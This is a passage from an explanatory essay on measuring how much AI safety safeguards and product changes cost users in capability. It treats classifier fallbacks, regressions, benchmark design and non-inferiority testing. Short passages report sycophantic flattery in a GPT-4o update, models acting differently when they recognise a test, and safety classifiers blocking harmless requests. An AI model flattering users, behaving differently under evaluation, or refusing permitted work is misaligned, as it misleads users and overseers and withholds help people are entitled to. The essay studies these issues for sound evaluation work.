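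A rate per session also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose 100 people have 20 sessions each, and 5% of all sessions fall back to the older model. Each person might have one session fall back, or five people might have all 20 of theirs fall back. The rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the product no longer works as advertised for those five people.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so comparing them shows what users lose because of the classifiers. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives scores for both on four coding and computer-use benchmarks.

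| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The first three losses are half a point or less. On Terminal-Bench the loss is 3.7 points, and 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those attempts had scored only 5.3 points lower on average, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, the overall score would have fallen by about 1.1 points.

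The larger loss may mean that the classifiers fire on tasks where the newer model has an unusually big lead, or that switching models mid-task itself hurts performance. It may also be partly chance. Each model attempted the benchmark's 89 tasks five times. With the variances assumed earlier for reasoning benchmarks (0.05 for lasting differences and 0.15 for random ones), the standard error of the difference would be about three points.

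These four benchmarks do not include biology or medicine, where the launch safeguards were broadest. The card's summary of results compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in those subjects, which indicates what a user would lose if every task fell back to Opus 4.8. The score would drop from 46.1% to 40% on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological research problems, and from 66.0 to 56.9 on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test. People whose work resembles these tests would lose six or nine points, compared with almost nothing for a typical programmer on SWE-bench.

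Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. The omission is reasonable, and Anthropic explains it in the card. But an average over only the benchmarks on which Fable 5 has a score leaves out a task for which its users can't use the new model at all.

### Scoring a task that a classifier interrupts

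A flagged request to Fable 5 can have different consequences in different products. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over. Developers who build their own software with Fable 5 through the Messages API get a refusal by default and have to set up a fallback themselves.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, independent evaluators could either retry a blocked prompt on Opus 4.8 or score the task as a failure. One evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of ten tests.

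The Terminal-Bench results show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. There, 20.9% of attempts fell back, so those attempts contributed between 5.2 and 20.9 points to Fable 5's score of 84.3. The possible range under other scoring rules can be calculated from these bounds.

| Treatment of attempts that fell back | Whose experience it describes | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 finishes the task | App users, and developers with a fallback | 84.3% |
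| Count as failures | Developers without a fallback | 63.4% to 79.1% |
| Leave out | Users whose tasks never trigger a classifier | 80.2% to 100% |

If blocked attempts count as failures, Fable 5's highest possible score is below Opus 4.8's 82.7%, so a developer with no fallback would get better results on this benchmark from the older model. If the evaluator leaves blocked attempts out, the remaining tasks might be easier, which could make Fable 5 look better than Mythos 5 even though the two share the same weights. That comparison would be fair only if the evaluator removed the same tasks from both.

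After Anthropic suspended and then restored access to Fable 5, the benchmark project BridgeMind published an extreme example. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 between two runs of BridgeMind's tests, according to the personal blog rentierdigital. Nine of the 12 TypeScript debugging tasks were switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and BridgeMind scored each of them as zero. Perfect results on the other three would give an average of only 25, so the published score must include some other component, but it mostly reflects how often the classifiers fired.

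BridgeMind's rule is a defensible way to measure how often Fable 5 itself will finish a debugging task. It is almost no use for measuring the model's debugging skill, and it overstates the loss for app users, who would still have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

A low refusal rate can understate how much safety classifiers affect users. In Anthropic's own test of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and 0.49% with Claude.ai's system prompt. Opus 4.8 also refused 0.49% on Claude.ai. These rates measure how often the user gets no help, so they can be tiny even when fallbacks are common, because an answer from the weaker model presumably doesn't count as a refusal.

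An evaluation plan should therefore state in advance how blocked tasks will be handled, and the rule should match the product the claim is about. Testing the underlying model's capability requires turning the classifiers off, whereas a test of an app should count the fallback's answers.

### Losses that the developer intends

Anthropic built some of these losses into Fable 5 on purpose. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with no safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The cybersecurity classifiers are meant to lower Fable 5 to about Opus 4.8's level, a loss of almost 80 percentage points. A non-inferiority test on this benchmark would be a mistake, because passing it would mean the safeguard had failed.

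Biology is harder to divide up. Anthropic's August post describes four kinds of request:

- clearly harmful requests, which the classifiers should block;
- dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons and which the classifiers should also block;
- requests in a safety margin, which are very likely harmless but which the classifiers block out of caution;
- clearly harmless requests, which should get through.

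According to the post, much legitimate work falls into the dual-use group. For example, scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's question about this removes no capability that Anthropic meant to keep, but the researcher still loses the help of the best available model.

A false-positive rate depends on which topics the developer chooses to restrict. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, so a block on dual-use virology does not count. If a developer added a topic to the restricted list, its false-positive rate could fall even though no user got more answers. Readers need the total rate of blocks for each group of users, as well as the share of blocks that the developer considers mistaken.

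The August update reduced the unintended part of the loss. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. It expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and expected doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

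The 85% figure is another average, so a student might see almost every fallback disappear while a virologist sees hardly any change. It is also a relative reduction, which doesn't show how often users will still be interrupted. If 5% of sessions had been affected and biology had caused half of all fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the share of affected sessions only to about 2.9%.

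Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The card's summary gives no rate for either comparison. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests. All users can, however, use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

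Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions with the new release. This figure probably refers to the August improvement, because the system card describes the biology safeguards as the same ones Anthropic deployed with Fable 5. If the two reductions were separate, together they would cut interventions by about 98%, which nobody has reported.

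For professional biologists, the larger change may be the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted people and organizations access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. This reduces the burden of refusals for those Anthropic accepts but not for others in the field, so an evaluator should report results for the two groups separately.

### The case for accepting the cost

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 described the model's safeguards as stricter than ideal and predicted that they would frustrate some users. The company said it wanted to release the model safely and quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it added that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that people seeking to do harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks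 or months.

The last argument is that the release left few people worse off than a delay would have. A biologist who uses Fable 5 gets much less than Mythos 5 could provide, but about as much as Opus 4.8 provided before the launch. Programmers and analysts whose work rarely triggers the classifiers get a better model sooner. This supports the decision to release the model, but what users lose because of the classifiers is still the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

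Users objected to how broad the safeguards were. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that went to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable 5 the best model available. The blog rentierdigital complained about ordinary coding, where the case for a block is weaker than in virology. It reported that Anthropic had warned, when it restored access, that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8. The warning lets customers plan for the fallback, but those who chose the new model for its debugging skill still don't get that skill on the affected requests.

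Anthropic's argument is strongest for the dual-use requests, where a mistaken answer could contribute to mass harm and a fallback lowers accuracy by several points. It is weaker for requests in the safety margin, because Anthropic considers those very likely harmless. The August update suggests that many of the early biology fallbacks could be avoided once Anthropic had time to refine the classifier.

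Disclosing a drawback is better than calling it statistically insignificant, but Anthropic could say more precisely how large it is. "Fewer than 5% of sessions" is an upper limit for the average user. A hospital or a software company would need the figure for its own kind of work, with an uncertainty interval, and a separate count of the blocks that Anthropic intends to keep.

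## A Claude Code change that passed its evaluations and still did harm

Even a precise figure for the right group of users is misleading if the evaluation does not measure what the change affects. Anthropic had this problem in early 2026 with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads, edits and runs a programmer's code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces weeks of complaints to three changes. Anthropic made them to save time and computation, not to improve safety, but like a developer who adds a safeguard, it needed to know whether the product still worked as well as before.

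### Three changes that made the product worse

In one change, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls (steps such as opening a file) to 25 words, and limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. After several weeks of testing with "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran", Anthropic shipped the instruction on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

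Anthropic does not say how many evaluations the broader set contained, how large they were or whether 3% means percentage points. If there were 20, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, one model would drop by three points or more on at least one of them by chance about 37% of the time. Both models would drop that much on the same evaluation only about 1% of the time if their errors were independent. The drop was therefore probably real, and withdrawing the instruction did users little harm.

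The first change, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even though they could change it. Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7, after users said they would rather have the more capable default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

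In that case the evaluations did detect a loss, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept it. The account mentions no margin. The loss was slight on average but may have been much larger on the hard tasks where long reasoning helps most.

The third change, introduced on March 26, had a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug, which the company fixed on April 10.

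### Why more questions would not have helped

Suppose the length limit has no effect on the original evaluations but lowers scores by three points on another kind of coding task. Running a hundred times as many of the original questions would make the confidence interval a tenth as wide, but it would still be centred near zero, so the developer would become more confident in the false conclusion that the limit does no harm. Small samples may also have contributed to the problem in Anthropic's case, but a larger sample would not reveal a loss in an ability that the questions do not test.

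Coding benchmarks often check only whether a program passes automated tests, which leaves out much of what programmers want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches had bugs or broke other code, and others were poorly written. A safety intervention could therefore make Claude's code harder to maintain without changing its benchmark score. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the study does not show a fixed limit on their ability.

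Scoring only the final result can also miss losses along the way. After an earlier series of faults in 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the problem partly "because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent that makes five errors and corrects them all gets full marks, but its user waits longer and pays for more computation. Recording the time, cost and number of steps for each task would catch some of these losses.

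Test conditions can also hide a loss. In the 2026 case, many of Anthropic's staff were not using the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which doesn't happen in an ordinary benchmark run.

Testing each change separately is not enough either. Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The developer should test the whole product as users will receive it, with its system prompt and default settings, and include long or interrupted sessions.

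### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A benchmark can test the right ability and still be too easy to show a loss. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS, a dataset with only seven categories, but its overall score across datasets was 0.208. An intervention that reduced a perfect model to BLOOM-7B's level would lower its SNIPS score by only 8.6 points.

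Equivalence is easy to show on a test where models score near the ceiling. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people rated models' answers to open-ended questions, and all 28 pairs of models near the ceiling were equivalent within five points. This shows that the models score similarly on those questions, but harder questions might still reveal differences between them.

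In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer reliably separate the best models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error and count saturation as high when the result is below about 0.6. But to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so 10,000 questions count as 100.

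On a benchmark of that size, this method puts scores of 91% and 89% only 0.47 standard errors apart, while the ordinary calculation for independent samples puts them 4.7 apart. A benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues class as saturated may therefore still detect a two-point loss. Their index is a useful warning, but the developer has to check whether the benchmark can detect the loss in question.

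The usual remedy is to use harder questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers are moving from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-bench Pro as models approach the older test's ceiling.

Another option is to compare how two versions reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a language model judge pairs of correct solutions and used its verdicts to predict the models' ability on harder questions. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of that from a baseline using only the saturated scores. But in mathematics and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of ten test periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The method is better suited to finding possible losses than to showing that a loss is below a margin.

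### Planting a known loss

A developer can test an evaluation's assay sensitivity with a positive control, by running the evaluation on a version known to be worse and requiring that it flag that version. Mutation testing in programming is similar. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes it as seeding artificial faults into a program and checking whether its tests detect them.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used positive controls to check evaluations of customer-service agents. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately crippled, for example by limiting the length of the model's messages. An automated check, which mostly didn't use a language model, determined whether each simulated customer's task was done. Three kinds of rater also scored the conversations from 1 to 7. The table compares the standard configuration with the crippled ones.

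| Configuration | Tasks completed | AI judge that sees the task and tool calls | AI judge that sees only the conversation | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 4.08 | 4.62 | 4.15 |
| 96-token limit on messages | 20% | 2.27 | 3.68 | 2.94 |
| Stopped after six steps | 0% | 2.70 | 4.87 | 4.64 |
| 72-token limit, 12 steps | 2% | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 48-token limit, stopped at first error | 0% | 1.65 | 3.85 | 2.69 |

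The human panel and the judge that saw only the conversation both failed the control, because they rated an agent that completed no tasks above the standard agent. The panel gave that agent 4.64 and the standard agent 4.15. It rated only 150 conversations in all, so the difference could be chance, but a sound measure of task success would have scored the agent that completed no tasks far lower. The judge that saw the full record passed, because it ranked all four crippled configurations last.

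That judge was much less reliable when the difference was small. Among 25 other agents, it ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates were within ten points (95% interval 12% to 50%), but in less than 1% of pairs further apart. Detecting a planted loss of 60 points therefore doesn't show that an evaluation can detect a loss of three. The planted loss should be about as large as the margin.

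A developer can create a loss of known size by mixing answers from two models. If a weaker model scores 30 points below the baseline, replacing a randomly chosen 10% of the baseline's answers with the weaker model's lowers the expected score by 0.10 × 30, or three points. For agents, the developer should switch models only between tasks, because switching partway through a task could cause problems of its own.

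The other 90% should be fresh answers from a second run of the baseline at its normal temperature. Reusing the original answers makes the control too easy to detect, because the two versions then always agree on those questions. Suppose only the baseline is right on 35% of questions and only the weaker model on 5%, which gives the 30-point gap. If the developer reuses the answers, the mixture has a discordance rate of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With 500 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the three-point loss about 96% of the time.

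If two runs of the baseline disagree on 15% of questions, using fresh answers raises the discordance rate to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.175. The chance of detecting the same loss then falls to about 49%, which is a more realistic estimate for a real intervention. With 2,000 questions, the chance would be about 94%.

The control should count as flagged only if the whole confidence interval is below zero. Failing the non-inferiority test is not enough, because a very noisy evaluation would fail every version, including a harmless one. The developer should also check that a second run of the baseline passes the non-inferiority test, much as Kübler and colleagues first ran harmless changes through their test for losses.

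The mixture tests the sample size, the scoring script and the analysis. It can also test coverage, depending on how the developer knows that the second model is 30 points worse. If that figure comes from the benchmark itself, the mixture scores three points lower on it by construction. If the figure comes from expert reviews of real work, the mixture is a more informative control. A model 30 points worse on real work might score only five points lower on an easy benchmark, and the mixture would then score half a point lower instead of three. The developer would learn that the benchmark shows only a sixth of the loss.

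### Losses that nobody thought to plant

Positive controls show only that an evaluation can detect the kinds of loss the developer plants. Bodhwani and colleagues also tried a free signal that records whether a conversation ended normally. It caught every conversation cut off partway and tracked task success across the 12 configurations slightly better than the paid judge did. But among 1,485 failures by the other agents, only 3.5% were conversations cut off partway. The signal missed the rest because those conversations ended normally, even though the customer's task was not done.

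Planting several faults helps. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) injected five into an agent system, including weaker reasoning, broken tool calls and an overfull context, and its monitoring score fell by 6.8 to 18.2 points. This is good evidence that the score responds to those five faults, but not that it would respond to others.

The choice of faults matters as well as their number. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) states that in mutation testing, only planted faults that resemble real bugs give meaningful insight into what a test suite can detect. A developer's past failures are therefore good controls. Anthropic could put the length limit and the reasoning bug back into a test version of Claude Code and require its new evaluations to detect both. For safety training, the control could be a model visibly damaged by an earlier recipe.

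### Whether any set of tests is enough

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still argue that no finite set of tests can show that an intervention reduced no capability. People use a general model for more tasks than anyone can list, so a model could do well on every tested task and still have completely lost the ability to do an untested one. Positive controls don't solve this, because the people who choose them also chose the evaluations and are likely to overlook the same abilities. Developers also adjust an intervention until it passes its tests, which makes the tested abilities the least likely to suffer.

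The sceptic is right that no evaluation can show that a safeguard leaves every capability intact. A developer can still show that it lowers accuracy on named tasks by less than two points, testing each task as a separate endpoint if the claim covers each one. Random samples of real requests extend the claim to average use during the sampling period, including tasks nobody thought to list, but they provide little evidence about rare tasks. If a task occurs in one session in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 sessions has about a 74% chance of missing it.

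The developer has to watch the product after release to catch losses that tests miss. For any change that might reduce intelligence, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. A gradual rollout is most informative if the developer randomly assigns users to the old and new versions. Anthropic's three changes reached different users on different dates, and the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

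If 5% of users get the new version and 80% of sessions normally succeed, about 2,600 independent sessions with the new version would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point drop in that success rate. The developer would need more sessions if each user contributed many of them.

A randomised comparison still depends on measuring the right outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT after a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Some expert testers had sensed that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. Monitoring limited the episode to a few days but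 did not prevent the harm.

Records of what an agent does can supplement user ratings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. A developer could track such a shift without waiting for complaints, which may come late when an agent runs unattended.

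With a safety intervention, users who stay on the old version also go without the new protection. That may be acceptable for a few weeks if the intervention reduces rude answers, but not if it blocks help with biological weapons. The developer has to release that second kind of safeguard to everyone at once and rely more on testing beforehand.

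## A full test plan for one safety-training run

Tern is an invented AI assistant that writes software, answers scientific questions and drafts documents. Its developer is about to train it to decline requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and wants to tell customers that they will lose no important capability. Tern's scores are invented too, but the calculations are real, and a developer could repeat them with its own numbers.

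### The claim and its four endpoints

The developer starts by writing down the claim it hopes to make:

> Safety training lowers Tern's success rate by less than 3 percentage points in agentic coding and by less than 2 in both scientific reasoning and instruction following. Users who compare answers from the two versions choose the safety-trained one more than 48% of the time.

In agentic coding, Tern works through a software task alone, running code and tests. The instruction-following questions include requirements that a script can check, such as a word limit or a file format. The developer declared the margins first, then estimated the discordance rates from a small pilot that used separate questions and an earlier safety-trained version of Tern.

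| Endpoint | Margin | Reason for the margin | Assumed discordance rate | Questions for 80% power on this endpoint | Questions for 80% power on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 3 points | Half the gain over the previous Tern | 20% | 1,374 | 2,347 |
| Scientific reasoning | 2 points | 10% more errors, the most that research customers would accept | 12% | 1,855 | 3,168 |
| Instruction following | 2 points | 200 more faulty documents a day, the most that support staff can repair | 10% | 1,546 | 2,640 |
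| User preference | 48% win rate | Cancellations rose after past updates that won less often | 100% | 3,864 | 6,601 |

The claim requires all four endpoints to pass. With 80% power on each, all four would pass only 41% of the time even if the training did no harm. The developer therefore uses the last column, which gives each endpoint 94.6% power.

For the preference endpoint, users see both versions' answers to the same request, unlabeled and in random order, and must choose one. Every comparison is therefore a win or a loss, so the discordance rate is 100%. A 48% win rate means 48 wins and 52 losses per 100 comparisons, a net loss of four points. The paired formula gives (2.486 × √1 / 0.04)², or about 3,864 comparisons, for this endpoint alone.

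Allowing ties would change both the required sample size and the meaning of the margin. If 30% of comparisons were ties and each counted as half a win, 80% power would take only about 2,705 comparisons. But a 48% win rate would then mean that the new version won only 47.1% of the comparisons in which users had a preference. A developer that allows ties should decide how to count them before it sees any.

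The requests are a random sample from the previous month. Without seeing either version's answers, two reviewers first remove the requests that the training is meant to make Tern refuse. Harmless requests stay in the sample even if the new version refuses them. Each user judges only one pair, because several judgements from the same person would be correlated.

### Rules fixed in advance

The developer will release one set of weights, so it plans one training run and fixes the random seed and stopping point beforehand. The claim covers only that model. A claim about the training recipe would need about five runs, because runs of the same recipe can differ.

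Each coding task has a one-hour limit, and a timeout counts as a failure because the user gets no finished work. If the developer instead excluded timeouts, and safety training raised their share from 2% to 4%, the results could hide a loss of up to two percentage points. If a server crash interrupts a task, the developer reruns the task for both versions. A script identifies these crashes from the logs without access to the label showing which version was running.

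Refusals on the first three endpoints also count as failures. The developer will report how many of the lost answers were refusals.

Before testing the trained model, the developer runs a positive control on each endpoint. The control is the baseline model's set of answers, with enough of them replaced by an older model's answers to lower the score by the full margin. If the discordance rates are as assumed, the evaluation will flag each control as worse than the baseline about 95% of the time. If it misses one, the developer can look for faults in the evaluation before anyone knows how the new model scores.

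Each endpoint passes if its whole 90% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the margin, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is otherwise inconclusive.

The developer may publish the full claim only if all four endpoints pass. If any endpoint fails, the developer may still make claims about individual endpoints, but only those that pass with Holm's correction for four tests.

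### The results and the sentence the developer may publish

In these invented results, "lost" is the number of questions that only the baseline got right, and "gained" is the number that only the new version got right. For preference, they are the numbers of comparisons the new version lost and won.

| Endpoint | Lost / gained | Result (90% interval) | Non-inferiority p value | Verdict before correction |
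|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 184 / 176 | −0.3 points (−1.2 to +0.7) | 0.002 | Pass |
| User preference | 3,355 / 3,246 | 49.2% wins (48.2% to 50.2%) | 0.028 | Pass |
| Agentic coding | 262 / 211 | −2.2 points (−3.7 to −0.7) | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Instruction following | 247 / 128 | −4.5 points (−5.7 to −3.3) | Above 0.99 | Fail |

The full claim is false, because instruction following fell by more than two points. Tern also got worse at agentic coding, but the loss could be smaller or larger than three points.

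With Holm's method, scientific reasoning passes easily, since its p value of 0.002 is below the first threshold of 0.0125. The preference result then misses the second threshold of 0.0167, so the developer can't present it separately as a success, although it would have counted towards the full claim.

The developer may publish this sentence:

> Safety training lowered our scientific-reasoning score by less than two points, if at all. It lowered instruction following by more than the two points we consider acceptable. We have not established that its effects on agentic coding and user preference are acceptable.

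It should also publish the table so that customers can apply their own margins. For example, a customer who uses Tern only for coding might accept a loss of up to 3.7 points.

The developer could still release this version if the safety gain justifies the loss, or it could change the training to improve instruction following and test again. If the developer had studied the failures on the old questions, the second test would need new ones, because the changed training might have fixed those particular errors without fixing the general weakness.

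### What half the budget would buy

Halving the number of questions makes every interval about 41% wider. Each endpoint's power falls from 94.6% to about 74%, and the chance that a harmless intervention passes all four falls from 80% to about 30%.

With half as many questions and the same percentages, the developer could not make any favorable claim. The p value for scientific reasoning would rise to 0.02, above Holm's first threshold. Preference would become inconclusive, with an interval from 47.7% to 50.6%, and agentic coding would stay inconclusive. Instruction following would still fail, because its loss is well above the margin.

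A developer that knows its budget in advance can instead drop the user-preference endpoint and make no claim about it. If every question and comparison cost the same, half the budget would pay for the first three endpoints with almost 80% joint power. But an hour of agentic coding costs far more than a short science question, so the developer should calculate the savings in money.

Keeping all four endpoints at the original power would require widening the margins to about 4.2 points for coding, 2.8 points for science and instruction following, and a 47.2% win rate for preference. The reasons for the original margins would not justify these wider ones, because support staff could still repair only 200 extra documents a day.

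### Looking before the planned end

A developer that repeats a test until it gets a pass will wrongly clear harmful interventions more than 5% of the time. If the true loss equals the margin and the developer tests after each fifth of the questions, stopping at the first pass, it will clear the intervention about 13% of the time. The developer will be tempted to retest agentic coding after running a few hundred more tasks, because the result is close to its margin.

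Some interim looks at the results are harmless. The developer can stop early to declare failure, since this can't produce a false pass. It can also count the questions on which the versions disagree, without learning which version was right, and adjust the sample size. In the Tern example, this count would have shown a discordance rate of 14% for instruction following, not the 10% assumed.

Clinical trials often plan several looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each one than a single test would. For five evenly spaced looks, one standard rule requires the estimate to be about 2.12 standard errors inside the margin, instead of the 1.645 required for a single test. This keeps the overall error rate at 5%, but a trial that runs to its planned end has less power than one with a single test.

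*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that lets the analyst check the results after every prompt. The analyst imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, no betting strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore reject the null at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

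They tested this on three open-weight models, after fine-tuning had removed the models' safety training to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the method detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when the model had not changed. The method also includes a tolerance for acceptable change, and its null hypothesis is that the change is within that tolerance. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the model has changed too much, but failing to reject it does not show that the change is acceptable.

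Tern's developer would have to reverse the null. For scientific reasoning, let x be −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained answer and 0 otherwise. After each question, the developer multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x + 0.02),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true loss is two points or more, x + 0.02 averages zero or less, so the wealth does not grow on average. With λ = 1/6, a lost answer multiplies the wealth by 0.837, a gained answer by 1.17 and an unchanged answer by 1.003.

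If safety training does no harm and the discordance rate is 12%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,800 questions on average. It reaches 20 within the planned 3,168 questions about 86% of the time, compared with a 95% success rate for the single test at the end. The developer loses some power but gains a good chance of stopping early, which matters more for expensive coding tasks than for science questions.

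### Checkpoints, judges and recognised tests

If Tern's developer wanted to release the best of several saved checkpoints, it would have to choose among them using separate questions, because choosing on the final test inflates the score. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls not using separate questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. To keep 3,168 science questions for Tern's final test, the developer would then have to collect 10,560 to 15,840 in total. The guidance says these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so a few hundred tuning questions might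 be enough.

The developer could save money on the preference endpoint by using another language model to judge the answers. But its ratings may favor some feature of the new version that users don't care about, such as a more cautious tone. If this adds three points to the new version's win rate, a true rate of 47% will appear as 50%, and collecting more comparisons won't fix the error.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking model judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses the human judgements to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge scores 20,000 pairs, and both the judge and users score another 2,000. The developer takes the judge's win rate on the 20,000 and adds the difference between the users' rate and the judge's on the 2,000. The squared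 standard error is approximately

0.25/20,000 + v/2,000,

where v is the share of pairs on which the judge and the users disagree. If they agree on 90% of pairs, the result is as precise as 4,000 human comparisons. If they agree on only 75%, it is worth about 1,800, fewer than the 2,000 the developer paid for. This simple form of the method is therefore useful only with a judge that usually agrees with users.

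A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. If both versions improved by the same amount under test conditions, the improvement would cancel in the comparison. But safety training could change how often Tern notices tests or how it responds to them. If the training makes Tern less careful in ordinary use but not in tests, the evaluation will understate the loss to users.

The network's guidance advises evaluators to report any case where the model mentions being tested, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Tern's developer could reword a random half of the science questions to look like ordinary requests and compare the loss in the two halves. With 3,168 questions, the 90% interval for the difference between those losses would extend about two points each way, so this check could detect a large effect but could not rule out a small one.

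### A developer who profits from a pass

Tern's developer chooses the questions, runs the test and writes the report, and it will sell more subscriptions if the safety-trained version passes. It could mislead customers without falsifying anything by testing several versions and reporting only one that passed. If it ran the whole study on five different versions, each with a true loss equal to the margin on one endpoint and no loss on the others, the chance of at least one pass would be up to 23%.

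Preregistration makes this harder to hide. The developer files the plan in a dated public registry before testing and commits to publishing the result whatever it is. The network's guidance describes preregistration as best practice in AI evaluation and extends it to draft reports, which evaluators should write before they receive the model. For Tern, the draft would contain the empty results table and the wording for each possible verdict.

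An AI study can follow this procedure without much difficulty. In *CoVeR*, Roh and Han (2026) fixed non-inferiority and equivalence margins before their full run. They had changed a search agent to make fewer calls to a second model, which checked whether the agent had found enough evidence. Every 95% interval for the change in accuracy was within 1.2 points of zero. The agent made 62–68% fewer calls on two of the three datasets and 93% fewer on the third. Roh and Han interpret the third dataset separately because the second model hardly ever signaled the agent to stop there, so skipping the calls could have little effect.

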